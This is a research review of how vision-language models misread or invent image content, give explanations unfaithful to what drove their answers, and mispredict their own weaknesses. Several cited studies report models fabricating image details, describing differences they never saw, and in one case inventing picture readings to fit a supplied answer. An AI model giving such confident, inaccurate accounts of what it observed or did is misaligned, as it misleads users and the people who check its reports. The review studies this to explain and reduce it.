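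A simpler explanation is that asking for a "best guess" made the model put less work into its answer, or that having to give a reason changed how it chose. A third prompt that mentions the missing image but asks the model to work as carefully as usual could help separate these possibilities. The comparison also covers only one model. It is good evidence that the prompt affects how much a model gets out of the text, but weaker evidence for two distinct ways of working. The paper describes its proposed mechanism as an inference that still needs testing.

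### From a missing image to a misread one

Describing an absent image and misreading a present one are different failures. When there is no image, there are no visual tokens, so the reply comes entirely from the text and the model's training. The model could avoid this error by checking whether it had received an image. That check wouldn't help when a model reads a clock showing 1:20 as 10:07, because the visual tokens are there and may well have influenced the answer. So a mirage rate of 60% doesn't mean that models ignore 60% of the images people send them.

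Vision-language models can produce precise details, technical vocabulary and phrases such as "based on the image provided" even when they are given no image, so finding these in a reply about a real image doesn't show that the model used it.

Later studies supplied an image that was useless for the question, which is closer to ordinary misreading. Miah (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on blank, noisy or unrelated images and found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports rates of 45.0% to 88.2% for ten models before special training. Its test included blank images and mismatched images, which were real and of the right kind but did not belong to the question, such as another patient's scan. A judge compared each reply with a caption of the image the model had received. The training eliminated mirages on blank images, but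 some remained on mismatched images, which are presumably harder to recognise as useless.

These rates are similar to those of late 2025, but the tests differ too much to show a trend. Rates also vary widely between models, as Hong and Quan's test with black images showed.

### Looking for mirages when the image is there

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the same behaviour in replies about real images. An answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so they looked for indirect evidence by asking each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like". If the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer without the image, they labelled the reply with the image "non-mirage-like". They discarded unclear cases.

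They then trained linear probes on activations recorded while the image was present, to tell the two groups apart. Because a probe could succeed just by recognising certain topics, they rephrased each question four times and looked for cases in which one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another did not. The two wordings in each pair share an image and a meaning. As a further check, they trained a simple classifier on the words of the replies alone, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

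| Model and method | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, probe | 75% | 65% | 68% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, words only | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, probe | 72% | 58% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, words only | 59% | 55% | 45% |

The probes did better than the words alone, but often not by much. Another kind of probe reached 97% accuracy by using the difference between a model's activations with and without the image. But the labels came from comparing the model's replies with and without the image, and that similarity probably accounts for some of the accuracy.

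The labels are the main weakness. A model asked about the colour of a banana may look at the picture and answer "yellow", but it would also answer "yellow" without the picture. The rule would label this reply mirage-like even though the model looked. For a yes-or-no question, the answers with and without the image will often agree by chance, and similar wording is then the only safeguard against a wrong label. So the probes may detect how predictable an answer is rather than whether the model used the image.

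Ben-Levi and colleagues also suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers straight from the text and another in which it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They base this mainly on the higher accuracy of the probes on VQA-RAD. GPT-5-mini labelled 98% of the mirage-like replies on that test as responses to questions that a person couldn't answer without the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. But a model can guess "no" to a question about pneumonia without any internal picture of a lung. The vision encoder and connector showed no trace of mirages either, but this is weak evidence because both members of a pair have the same image, and in the usual design the encoder processes it without access to the question. They present the two kinds as a hypothesis and describe their evidence as correlational.

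### True observations and wrong answers

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often including statements about the image. A statement such as "the hour hand is just past 8" might make a reader trust the answer more, but it can be false, or it can be true and have no effect on the answer.

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) checked models' reasoning for false statements about the image. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, split the reasoning into steps, picked out those that referred to the image and marked whether each described it accurately. On 300 samples, its ratings correlated at 0.69 with those of two human annotators. Models sometimes reached correct answers after false observations and wrong answers after true ones.

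On MMVP, the test built from image pairs that a common encoder confuses, a small model called ThinkLite-VL answered only 35.0% of the questions correctly, although just 8.4% of its visual statements were false. It may have reasoned badly from accurate observations, or the few false statements may have been the ones its answers depended on. The judge could also have missed some misreadings, since it is a vision-language model too and may confuse the same pairs.

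Uppaal and colleagues then had another model flag false statements for ThinkLite-VL to rewrite. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the checker, false statements fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, false statements fell to 2.1%, but accuracy dropped to 32.0%. If false statements had caused most of the wrong answers, removing most of those statements should have raised accuracy far more.

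### Same or different?

A model can rely less on prior knowledge when it has to compare two nearly identical pictures. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 pairs with known differences, made by recolouring, moving or removing objects in photographs. The researchers asked 12 models whether the two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. If a model answers "yes" to both questions, at least one answer follows the question's wording rather than the pictures. The table shows how often this happened on pairs with a single difference.

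| Model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.5% | 27.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 12.2% |

The three closed models contradicted themselves more often when the difference was harder to find. Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself less often on the hard pairs because it wrongly called 90.1% of them the same, up from 76.0% of the easy pairs.

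On image pairs with two to five differences, models first had to count the differences and then describe them. GPT-4o judged each description against the known edits. The best model, GLM-4.5V, got 58.3% of its descriptions right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 40.4%. Models did better on the counts, where a close number earned partial credit, with GLM-4.5V scoring 92.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.7%. Lv and colleagues call this gap between counting and describing "seeing but lying".

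The scores don't support either half of that phrase. Given the mix of pairs in the test, a program that always answered "three" would score between 69% and 77% on counting. The request for descriptions also repeated the model's own count as a fact ("There are two differences in the picture"), which encouraged a model that had counted too many to invent the extra ones. The test shows that many of the described differences were false, but not that the models had seen the real ones.

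Another of their examples bears more directly on whether observations lead to answers. When a prompt supplied the answer to a problem with a picture, a model invented values to fit that answer, presented them as readings from the picture, and used faulty arithmetic to reach the answer.

### Changing the evidence

Researchers can test whether an observation affects a model's answer by changing the observation and seeing whether the answer changes. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, that can zoom in on part of an image while they reason. In one condition, the researchers replaced the enlarged region with one from elsewhere in the image. In another, they kept the region and inserted mistakes into the written reasoning.

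On V*, which tests small details in large photographs, the wrong region lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point for DeepEyes and 1.6 points for Pixel-Reasoner, which could be chance. Mistakes in the text lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points. The enlarged regions were often of little use to begin with. When GPT-4o answered from those regions alone, it was right on 59% of the questions for DeepEyes and 41% for Pixel-Reasoner.

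So a model can appear to inspect a detail and then answer as if it had not. It may still have used the image, because its input included the original photograph, which may have been enough. The written reasoning clearly affected the answers, so the answer may well follow a misreading in it, even when a correct close-up is available.

The most direct test of everyday explanations removes the evidence from the photograph itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes how an image editor erased one object, such as a backpack, from each photograph. The test has about 5,300 cases, which use roughly 3,400 different photographs. In each case, eight open models answered a question about the photograph before and after the edit, and the researchers measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

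shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in probability)

If removing the backpack lowers one answer from 70% to 40% and raises another from 20% to 50%, the shift is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3. The backpack evidently mattered, so an honest explanation should mention it. When the shift is close to zero, there is less reason to. The score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object, so zero means no relation. These are averages over the eight models:

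| Order | Questions about everyday scenes | Judging whether a sentence fits a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explain | 0.303 | 0.264 |
| Reason first, then answer | 0.200 | 0.129 |

Explanations therefore contain only a little information about what mattered. At a correlation of 0.303, mentions account for about 9% of the variation in the shifts. Some of the weakness comes from the method, since a manual check of 141 examples found faults in about 12% of the edits or their descriptions.

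For all eight models and both sets of questions, reasoning written before the answer matched the evidence less well than an explanation added afterwards. This seems strange, since the earlier reasoning could have influenced the answer. A control experiment with Qwen3.5-9B suggests a partial explanation. In 500 cases, the researchers ran the photograph through the editor without removing anything. When the model answered first, its answer shifted by an average of 0.035, compared with 0.096 when an object was removed. When it reasoned first, the average shift was 0.079 without a removal and 0.138 with one. More than half of the shift in the reasoning-first condition therefore appeared even when no object had been removed. Small changes in the image probably led the model to write different reasoning, which then changed the answer. This noise would lower the correlation even if the reasoning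 mentioned the right objects as reliably as the later explanations did.

Even if the correlation were high, a model could respond to the backpack when it chooses its answer and mention the backpack in its explanation without either one causing the other.

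## Why do models answer fluently instead of saying they cannot see?

No single cause explains why models answer fluently after misreading an image. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Visual detail can reach a model without reaching its words, training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image, grading rewards guesses over admissions, and training data seldom contain an admission that an image is missing or unreadable. All four could be true at once, but they predict different failures. (When a detail disappears because a service shrank the photograph, the misreading needs no further explanation, but the missing admission does.)

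### Solved in the encoder, wrong in the answer

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton et al., 2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven simple tasks such as deciding whether two circles overlap or counting how many times two lines cross. The four commercial models tested averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. Those models are long out of date, but one experiment in the paper still helps explain such failures.

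The researchers trained linear probes on the output of the vision encoders in two small open models. The probes solved the circle and line tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, and they did as well on the output of the connector. The models themselves got 33% and 38% of the line questions right (guessing gives 33%) and 73% and 84% of the circle questions (guessing gives 50%). So the information needed for the right answer had reached the language part, which often failed to turn it into correct answers.

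Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also suggest that models fail because the encoder processes the image before it receives the question, so it cannot focus on the gap between the circles. Their own probes are evidence against this, at least for these two models, because the encoder's output still contained the answer.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes, since they were trained on 8,880 labelled pictures of circles and 4,410 of lines. A probe trained on nearly touching circles also handled circles further apart, but one trained on well-separated circles did poorly on close ones. A language component trained on few hard cases may likewise never learn to use the detail it receives.

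### Shapes without names

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, used a method that needs no trained probe. A model saw a marked item in one picture and had to pick the matching item from four in another. The researchers also compared the model's internal representation of the marked item with its representations of the four candidates to find the most similar one. If the most similar candidate is the correct match but the model picks a different one, the model has failed to use information it already had.

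They suspected that models match things by naming them. A bicycle's pedal has a name, but the joint between the handlebars and the stem has no common one. The researchers therefore compared named points with unnamed ones, common shapes with random squiggles, and celebrities with computer-generated faces. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing gives 25%:

| Items to match | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Internal comparison |
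|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed points | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities it recognised | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unfamiliar faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The model did worse on items without names, and its answers fell further short of the internal comparison. With squiggles, reasoning in words lowered its accuracy by 19 points. An example from the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B shows how this can happen. That model described the marked squiggle as having a prominent "roof-like" structure at the top and reported the same structure only in option B. It used this specific, fluent description as evidence for choosing B, which was wrong.

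The researchers also used the logit lens, a technique that translates the activations at each layer into the closest word in the model's vocabulary. For a picture of a star, the later layers of Gemma 3 12B produced words such as "triangle" and "pointed", then "star", and finally "five". For one squiggle, they produced "legs".

These comparisons don't prove that names make the difference, because squiggles are also harder to tell apart than a star and a circle. Even the internal comparison dropped from 100% to 86.1%. Shahgir and colleagues therefore kept the squiggles the same and taught two small models names for ten of them. The training used single pictures with one or two shapes and never asked the models to match shapes across pictures. This is how often the models then matched the squiggles correctly in a direct answer:

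| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names, such as "Mary" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Object names, such as "brick" | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every set of names the models learned for the shapes helped, even meaningless strings. After learning object names, the Qwen model labeled the marked squiggle a stack of bricks, found the other squiggle with that label and answered correctly. But the training also made the internal comparison more accurate, so the models had learned to represent the shapes better, which may account for some of the gain.

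The models also did not need names to match shapes. When the researchers trained them directly on 1,000 matching problems with squiggles, both got 98.7% right on new squiggles of the same complexity. They scored 90.5% and 99.3% on small, medium-difficulty mazes, which they had never practised on. Their design therefore allows direct visual comparison, but they had not learned it in their ordinary training.

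The evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and some results don't fit the explanation. Gemma 3 4B matched paintings by style about equally badly whether or not it recognised the painters (35.6% and 36.0%). Liu and colleagues compared an encoder before and after its training as part of a model, and found that visual detail can also disappear before it reaches the language part.

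In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the same errors occur because models are poor at examining an image one part at a time. In their tests of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models, accuracy tended to be lower on geometric patterns that took people longer (a correlation of −0.73). The models also counted overlapping shapes better when each had its own colour.

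Both accounts can explain the effect of colour, because a model can inspect "the red one" and "the blue one" in turn, but it can also just name them. An experiment could separate the accounts by using several shades of blue that people can tell apart but have no everyday names for. If colour helps by providing names, most of the benefit should disappear. Shahgir and colleagues' matching results already suggest that step-by-step inspection isn't always necessary, since their trained models matched squiggles correctly without any written reasoning.

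Neither account explains why a model that can't compare two squiggles doesn't admit it.

### The cost of ignoring the image

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* starts from the way models learn. For each training example, the model assigns a probability to the correct answer, and training lowers the average of this loss:

loss = −ln p(correct answer | question, image)

Suppose a model ignores the image completely. The best it can do is predict how often each answer goes with the question. Its average loss is then the entropy H(A | Q), which measures how uncertain the answer A remains once the question Q is known. A model that makes full use of the image V can reduce its loss to H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains when the image is known too. The difference is the price of ignoring the image:

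extra loss = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly determines the answer, this term is close to zero, and a model that ignores the image does almost as well as one that uses it.

Take an animal that has four legs in 99% of its pictures and three in the other 1%. A model that ignores the picture does best by giving "four" a probability of 0.99 and "three" a probability of 0.01. Its average loss is

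−0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 = 0.010 + 0.046 = 0.056 nats

A nat is a unit of information, and a fair coin toss carries 0.693 nats. If the picture always shows clearly how many legs the animal has, a perfect counter has zero loss, so counting the legs reduces the loss by only 0.056 nats per question. If half the animals had three legs, counting would reduce it by 0.693 nats, about twelve times as much.

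This also explains how a well-calibrated model can be confidently wrong about an unusual picture. Suppose the model answers "four" with 99% probability on each of a hundred pictures, and one of them shows three legs. It is wrong on that picture but right on the other 99, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

The tendency to give altered animals their usual number of legs fits this explanation well, and so does a result from BlindTest. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted the overlapping circles in pictures with more than five, it answered "five", the number of rings in the Olympic logo, 99.74% of the time.

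For clocks, the loss a model incurs by ignoring the picture depends on which times the training pictures show. If all twelve hours are equally common, ignoring the picture adds ln 12, or 2.48 nats, of loss for the hour alone. If 90% of the clocks show an hour of ten and the rest are spread evenly over the other hours, it adds only 0.56 nats. Advertisements full of watches set to 10:10 would therefore weaken the pressure to read the hands, though not remove it.

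The paper's conclusion that more data of the same kind could not separate a model that uses the image from one that doesn't is too strong. By the paper's own equation, using the image lowers the loss whenever the image adds anything, if only slightly on predictable questions. The argument therefore needs the further hypothesis that the language part starts out so good at predicting answers from text that the visual part receives little correction.

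Many answers cannot be predicted without the image. Across the ten subject areas in the paper's test, having the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points. Where the gain is large, a model that ignored the image would get many more questions wrong, and errors must have some other cause.

### What a guess is worth

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models with students who bluff in an exam. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right.

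They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. The test maker chooses a confidence threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of having read a clock correctly:

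| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

(For a threshold of 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Their argument concerns language models in general, but many image tests use the same scoring. *Humanity's First Exam*, for instance, counted declining to answer as a wrong answer. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's own summary of the research, says that standard training and evaluation both reward guessing.

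The mathematics is sound, but the argument also assumes that developers train their models to do well on such tests. That is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment in which different grading made a model more candid. The closest evidence is a pair of charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The charts show that later training can damage calibration, but not that the grading was responsible.

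The incentive also discourages abstaining more than hedging. A model that answers "7:45, though it could be 8:45" may still get credit if the grader accepts its first choice. That could be one reason hedges were more common than refusals among the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*.

Better grading would help only if the model's confidence falls when it misreads something. On severely darkened images, a small Qwen model named 22% of dishes correctly but stated 87% confidence. With a 75% confidence threshold for answering, it would still answer and lose about 2.1 points per question on average. If the model has a more accurate signal of its errors than the confidence it states, penalizing wrong answers during training could teach it to use that signal.

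Kalai and colleagues distinguish this incentive from the causes of the errors themselves. Their closest example to a visual misreading is a spelling error. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Language models receive words in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the right answer by spelling the word out, which it could do because it had learned how the chunks are spelled. A vision-language model can't use similar reasoning to recover the angle of a clock hand if its visual tokens don't contain it.

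### Admissions missing from the training data

If no training example has a missing image, training affects how a model responds to one only indirectly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* argues that the model then answers about the image that would most probably accompany the question. For a question about "my skin mole", that image may well show a worrying mole, which would fit the alarming diagnoses that Gemini 3 Pro gave when no scan was attached.

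The paper tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on different sets of examples. The table shows how often the model then produced a mirage, and how often it wrongly declined to answer when it had the right image. An unsuitable image "of the same kind" might be another patient's X-ray.

| Extra training examples | Mirage, blank image | Mirage, wrong image of the same kind | Mirage, wrong image of another kind | Declined with the right image |
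|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training only on suitable images raised the model's accuracy on such images from 49.0% to 56.2%, but it also made the model invent an answer for nearly every unsuitable image. A developer who measured only accuracy on suitable images would have considered the model improved.

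The model also learned to decline only in situations similar to its training examples. Training on examples with blank images eliminated mirages on blank images, but the mirage rate on wrong images was still 91.6%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about a valid image did little to help when the image itself was the problem.

Another experiment helps separate this explanation from the small penalty for ignoring the image. The researchers trained the model's connector to match each question with its correct image, without showing it any examples of declining. The mirage rate on the main test rose from 45.0% to 72.6%, so strengthening the link between questions and images was not enough to make the model decline when an image was unsuitable.

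The paper's claim that ordinary training data contain no examples with absent or mismatched images is too strong. Before any extra training, the model avoided a mirage on more than half of the unsuitable images, either by pointing out the problem or describing what the image really showed. Training only on the right images almost eliminated this behaviour, so the model must have learned it earlier. At least one public data set, VizWiz, also contains visual questions that can't be answered. The developers of the largest models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check how rare such examples are.

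Training a model to decline is harder when it misreads an image than when the image is missing. The model trained on all the kinds of image did decline more often as the researchers blurred a valid image, with its refusal rate rising from 22.2% to 74.8%, although none of its training images had been deliberately blurred. But a sharp image of a clock that a model misreads looks like any other clock image in its training data, where the usual reply is a time. Unlike "This image is blank", which is correct for every model, "I can't read this clock" is appropriate only for a model that can't read it, so a developer would first have to find out which clocks that particular model misreads before writing such training examples.

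### Matching explanations to failures

| Failure | Explanation that fits it best |
|---|---|
| "Four" for a five-legged dog | Ignoring the image costs little in training |
| A wrong match between two squiggles | Visual detail doesn't reach the model's words |
| A diagnosis of a scan that nobody attached | Training lacked examples of admitting that an image is missing |
| A definite reading after reasoning that called the needle "tricky to pinpoint" | Grading rewards guesses |
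| 10:07 for a station clock at 1:20 | No single explanation |

The clock misreading is hard to explain because a model can't reliably guess the time on a station clock without using the picture. The exact angle of a clock hand has no everyday name, so it might be as hard to put into words as a squiggle, but Shahgir and colleagues did not test clocks. Even if that difficulty explains the misreading, it would not explain why the model expresses no doubt.

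If models miscount legs because the number is so predictable, training on animals with varying numbers of legs should help. Such training did help two small Qwen models, but most of their errors remained. Predictability therefore probably explains only part of the problem. However, the training used simple drawings, and the models may have had trouble applying what they learned to other pictures.

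Researchers could test the effect of grading by training two copies of a model on the same images and penalising wrong answers in only one of them. If grading keeps models from expressing doubt, the penalised copy should misread about as many images as the other, but decline to answer about more of those it misreads. If it declines equally often whether its reading is right or wrong, it has no usable signal of its errors, and changing the grading won't be enough.

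### Blurring the part that matters

In Zhang's study, encoders registered a blur that hardly affected the answer. Across six open models and three perception tests, the blur barely changed the model's next-token probabilities on 40% to 97% of the questions. The larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models was no more sensitive to the blur than the smaller one.

Qwen3-VL-8B evidently used the images, but often not the part relevant to the question. In a sample of 200 questions, blurring that part left the model's output nearly unchanged in 41.5% of cases, while blurring the whole image did so in only 6%.

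Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.40 between pairs of models and 0.37 between models from different families. This suggests that the cause lies in the questions, or in how developers train all these models, more than in one design. The small penalty for ignoring the image would produce this pattern, because how much an image adds depends on the question. Researchers could test this explanation directly by checking whether the questions on which models are insensitive are also the ones they can answer without the image.

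But a model's output can stay the same even when the model has used the evidence. A blurred dog is often still recognisable as a dog, so the answer to "Is there a dog?" should not change. Zhang's probes detected only that a blur was present, which is easier than extracting the answer.

A model that is sensitive to the right part of an image can still misread it. On MMVP, which uses pairs of easily confused images, Qwen3-VL-8B got 25.0% wrong in the fifth of questions where it was most sensitive and 15.0% wrong in the fifth where it was least sensitive. But on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, it got none wrong in the most sensitive fifth and 10.5% wrong in the least sensitive fifth.

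## Do models know in advance which visual tasks they do badly?

Vision-language models can barely predict which visual tasks they will do badly. Their forecasts of their own accuracy identify the harder of two tasks only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Other models' results are far better predictors of which tasks a model will find hard.

Confidence signals for individual readings measure doubt about a single answer, which is different from recognizing a weakness at a whole kind of task. A model that could predict its poor accuracy on clocks could warn a user before anyone sent a photograph, but it might still be unable to tell which of its readings were wrong. A model could also assign low confidence to its wrong readings and still overestimate its overall accuracy on clocks, forecasting 90%.

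A model can also predict which tasks are hard for models in general without being able to predict its own particular weaknesses. If nearly every model does worse at visual mathematics than at judging depth, a model that forecasts this is right, but it could have learned it from articles about AI. If the same model also counts unusually badly for its class, only a forecast that reflects this weakness shows self-knowledge.

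### Forecasts before the first question

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 27 open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters and six closed ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They sorted 12,855 questions from 19 existing benchmarks into 13 kinds of task, such as counting, reading text and judging depth, and scored the forecasts on the 11 kinds that ranked models reliably. In the main tests, they turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting where a model allowed it.

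Before a model answered any test questions, Kim and Moon gave it the name of one kind of task, a one-sentence definition and two example questions with their images. They then asked what percentage of 100 new questions of this kind it would answer correctly, and averaged the replies over three wordings. In a second format, they described two kinds of task and asked which one the model would do better on.

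Of the 26 open models that kept to the answer format, 23 forecast higher scores than they got. On average, the 26 models forecast 84% and scored 72%. The strongest closed models forecast scores that were too low, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra's average forecast of 86% was close to its average score of 87%, but its forecasting errors on individual tasks had cancelled out. For example, its lowest forecast was for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%, one of its best results.

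Kim and Moon therefore compared tasks in pairs. They used the seven kinds on which models' relative strengths were consistent from one test to another, which makes 21 pairs, and gave more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. These are the averages for the open models:

| Way of picking the harder task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Direct choice between the two tasks | 42% |
| Guessing | 50% |
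| The model's forecasts about itself | 52% |
| The model's forecasts about "a typical vision-language model" | 59% |
| The other models' average accuracy | 94% |

More accurate models were no better than weaker ones at identifying in advance which visual tasks they would do badly. Among the closed models, only Claude Haiku 5.5 beat the other models' average (85% against 70%), and its score fell to 49% when it had to choose directly.

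The models' direct choices were worse than guessing partly because the models had the main pattern in their accuracy backwards. On average, they forecast accuracy 7 points higher for reasoning tasks, such as visual mathematics and expert questions, than for perception tasks, such as counting and reading text. Their actual accuracy was 10 points higher on the perception tasks.

The 94% is a demanding standard because it comes from other models' results on the same test questions, while the model had only a short description and two examples of each task. The examples could also mislead. The two for visual mathematics were finding an angle in a figure and completing "It is (_) to eight" from a picture of a clock, but the test also included competition problems. With four other sets of examples, the forecasts picked the harder task in 58% to 68% of pairs, so 52% is the lowest of five results.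 But with the same examples, the models made better forecasts for a typical model than for themselves, so they had some information about which tasks are hard in general that they did not use in forecasting their own results.

Such forecasts would be little help in deciding which tasks to hand to a stronger system. On a scale where random order scores 0 and the ideal order scores 1, handing off the tasks with the lowest forecasts first scored 0.02. Ordering the tasks by the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

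### Separating self-knowledge from shared difficulty

Models mostly share the same weaknesses. In the open models' results, the difficulty of the task accounts for 44% of the variation and the model's overall performance for 36%. The remaining 20% is mostly strengths and weaknesses specific to each model. These shift a model's accuracy on a task by about 6.5 points, compared with 1.6 points from sampling noise alone.

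To test whether forecasts reflect this individual part, Kim and Moon used a partial correlation, which removes whatever the other models' average already explains. They fit one straight line to the model's accuracy and another to its forecasts, both against the other models' average:

accuracy = a + b × others' average + e

forecast = c + d × others' average + f

The residual e is positive where the model does better than its line suggests, and f is positive where it expects to. The score is the correlation between the two residuals. Here is an invented example with four tasks:

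| Task | Others' average | Accuracy | e | Forecast | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics | 60% | 64% | +4 | 83% | +3 |
| Charts | 70% | 66% | −4 | 80% | −5 |
| Counting | 80% | 76% | −4 | 91% | +1 |
| Depth | 90% | 94% | +4 | 96% | +1 |

The line for accuracy gives 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the line for forecasts gives 80, 85, 90 and 95. The partial correlation is

(4×3 + 4×5 − 4×1 + 4×1) / √(64 × 36) = 32 / 48 = 0.67

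where 64 and 36 are the sums of the squared residuals. This model is overconfident on every task, but it partly knows where it is unusual. A model that forecasts 85% for everything scores zero, and so does one whose forecasts only follow the other models' average.

The models' own forecasts scored an average of +0.12 across the 26 open models, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. As a check, Kim and Moon replaced each model's forecasts with those that other models had made about themselves, which scored −0.01. The interval for the difference just includes zero. With the other sets of examples, the models' own forecasts scored only +0.02 to +0.05, so they may not reflect any self-knowledge.

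GLM-4.6V-Flash, which Kim and Moon picked as a typical open model, scored +0.33. Nearly all of that came from the text-reading task, where the model's accuracy and its own prediction of that accuracy were both unusually high. Without that task, the correlation between the ten remaining pairs of residuals is slightly negative.

### Crowded and blurred pictures

Kim and Moon showed models three example questions at a given level of blur, compression, resolution or crowding, and asked them to predict their accuracy on 100 such questions.

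Models' counting accuracy falls steeply as the number of objects grows, but their forecasts hardly reflected this. Of the 27 open models, 22 gave nearly the same forecast for photographs with 21 to 50 objects as for those with one to three, and none forecast a drop of ten points or more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast their drops in accuracy comparatively well, partly because those drops were much smaller.

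With blur, the open models made the opposite mistake. Nearly all predicted that their accuracy would fall, and 23 of 25 predicted too large a fall, often to zero. A forecast of zero is partly reasonable, because a model that guesses correctly on a multiple-choice question hasn't read the picture. But the example pictures showed both the blur and the crowds, and only the blur lowered the forecasts much, so the models seem to base their forecasts on how bad a picture looks.

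### What past results teach

Kim and Moon showed the models their past results by including up to 15 earlier questions of the same kind in the prompt, with the model's answers and whether each was correct. With 15 questions, the average error of the forecasts fell from 22 points to 12. When Kim and Moon left out whether the answers were correct, the error fell only to 19, so the models could hardly tell from their own answers how well they had done.

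The models used the marks as a count of correct answers, and a single line giving that count worked about as well as the full record. When Kim and Moon showed each model another model's record as if it were its own, all 26 models moved their forecasts towards that record, by 5.4 points for every 10 points of difference between the two records.

A tally covers only tasks the model has already tried. To see whether self-knowledge extends to new ones, Kim and Moon fine-tuned three open models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on types of tasks left out of training. They also trained a copy of each model to predict a different model's accuracy.

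| Model | Forecast minus accuracy: untrained | Trained on own results | Trained on another's | Harder task picked: untrained | Trained on own results | Trained on another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.6 | +2.3 | −7.5 | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-31B | +12.8 | −0.9 | −9.1 | 57% | 48% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | +14.8 | +0.2 | +7.6 | 50% | 68% | 52% |

Each model learned how well it performed overall when trained on its own results, and how well another model performed overall when trained on that model's results. Neither kind of training reliably helped it predict which unseen tasks were harder, although the other models' average results identified the harder task in 94% to 96% of pairs. GLM-4.6V-Flash improved the most, with its partial correlation rising from about zero to +0.36. But the correlation rose to +0.40 when the training data came from a model with nearly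 opposite strengths, so the gain did not come from learning about itself.

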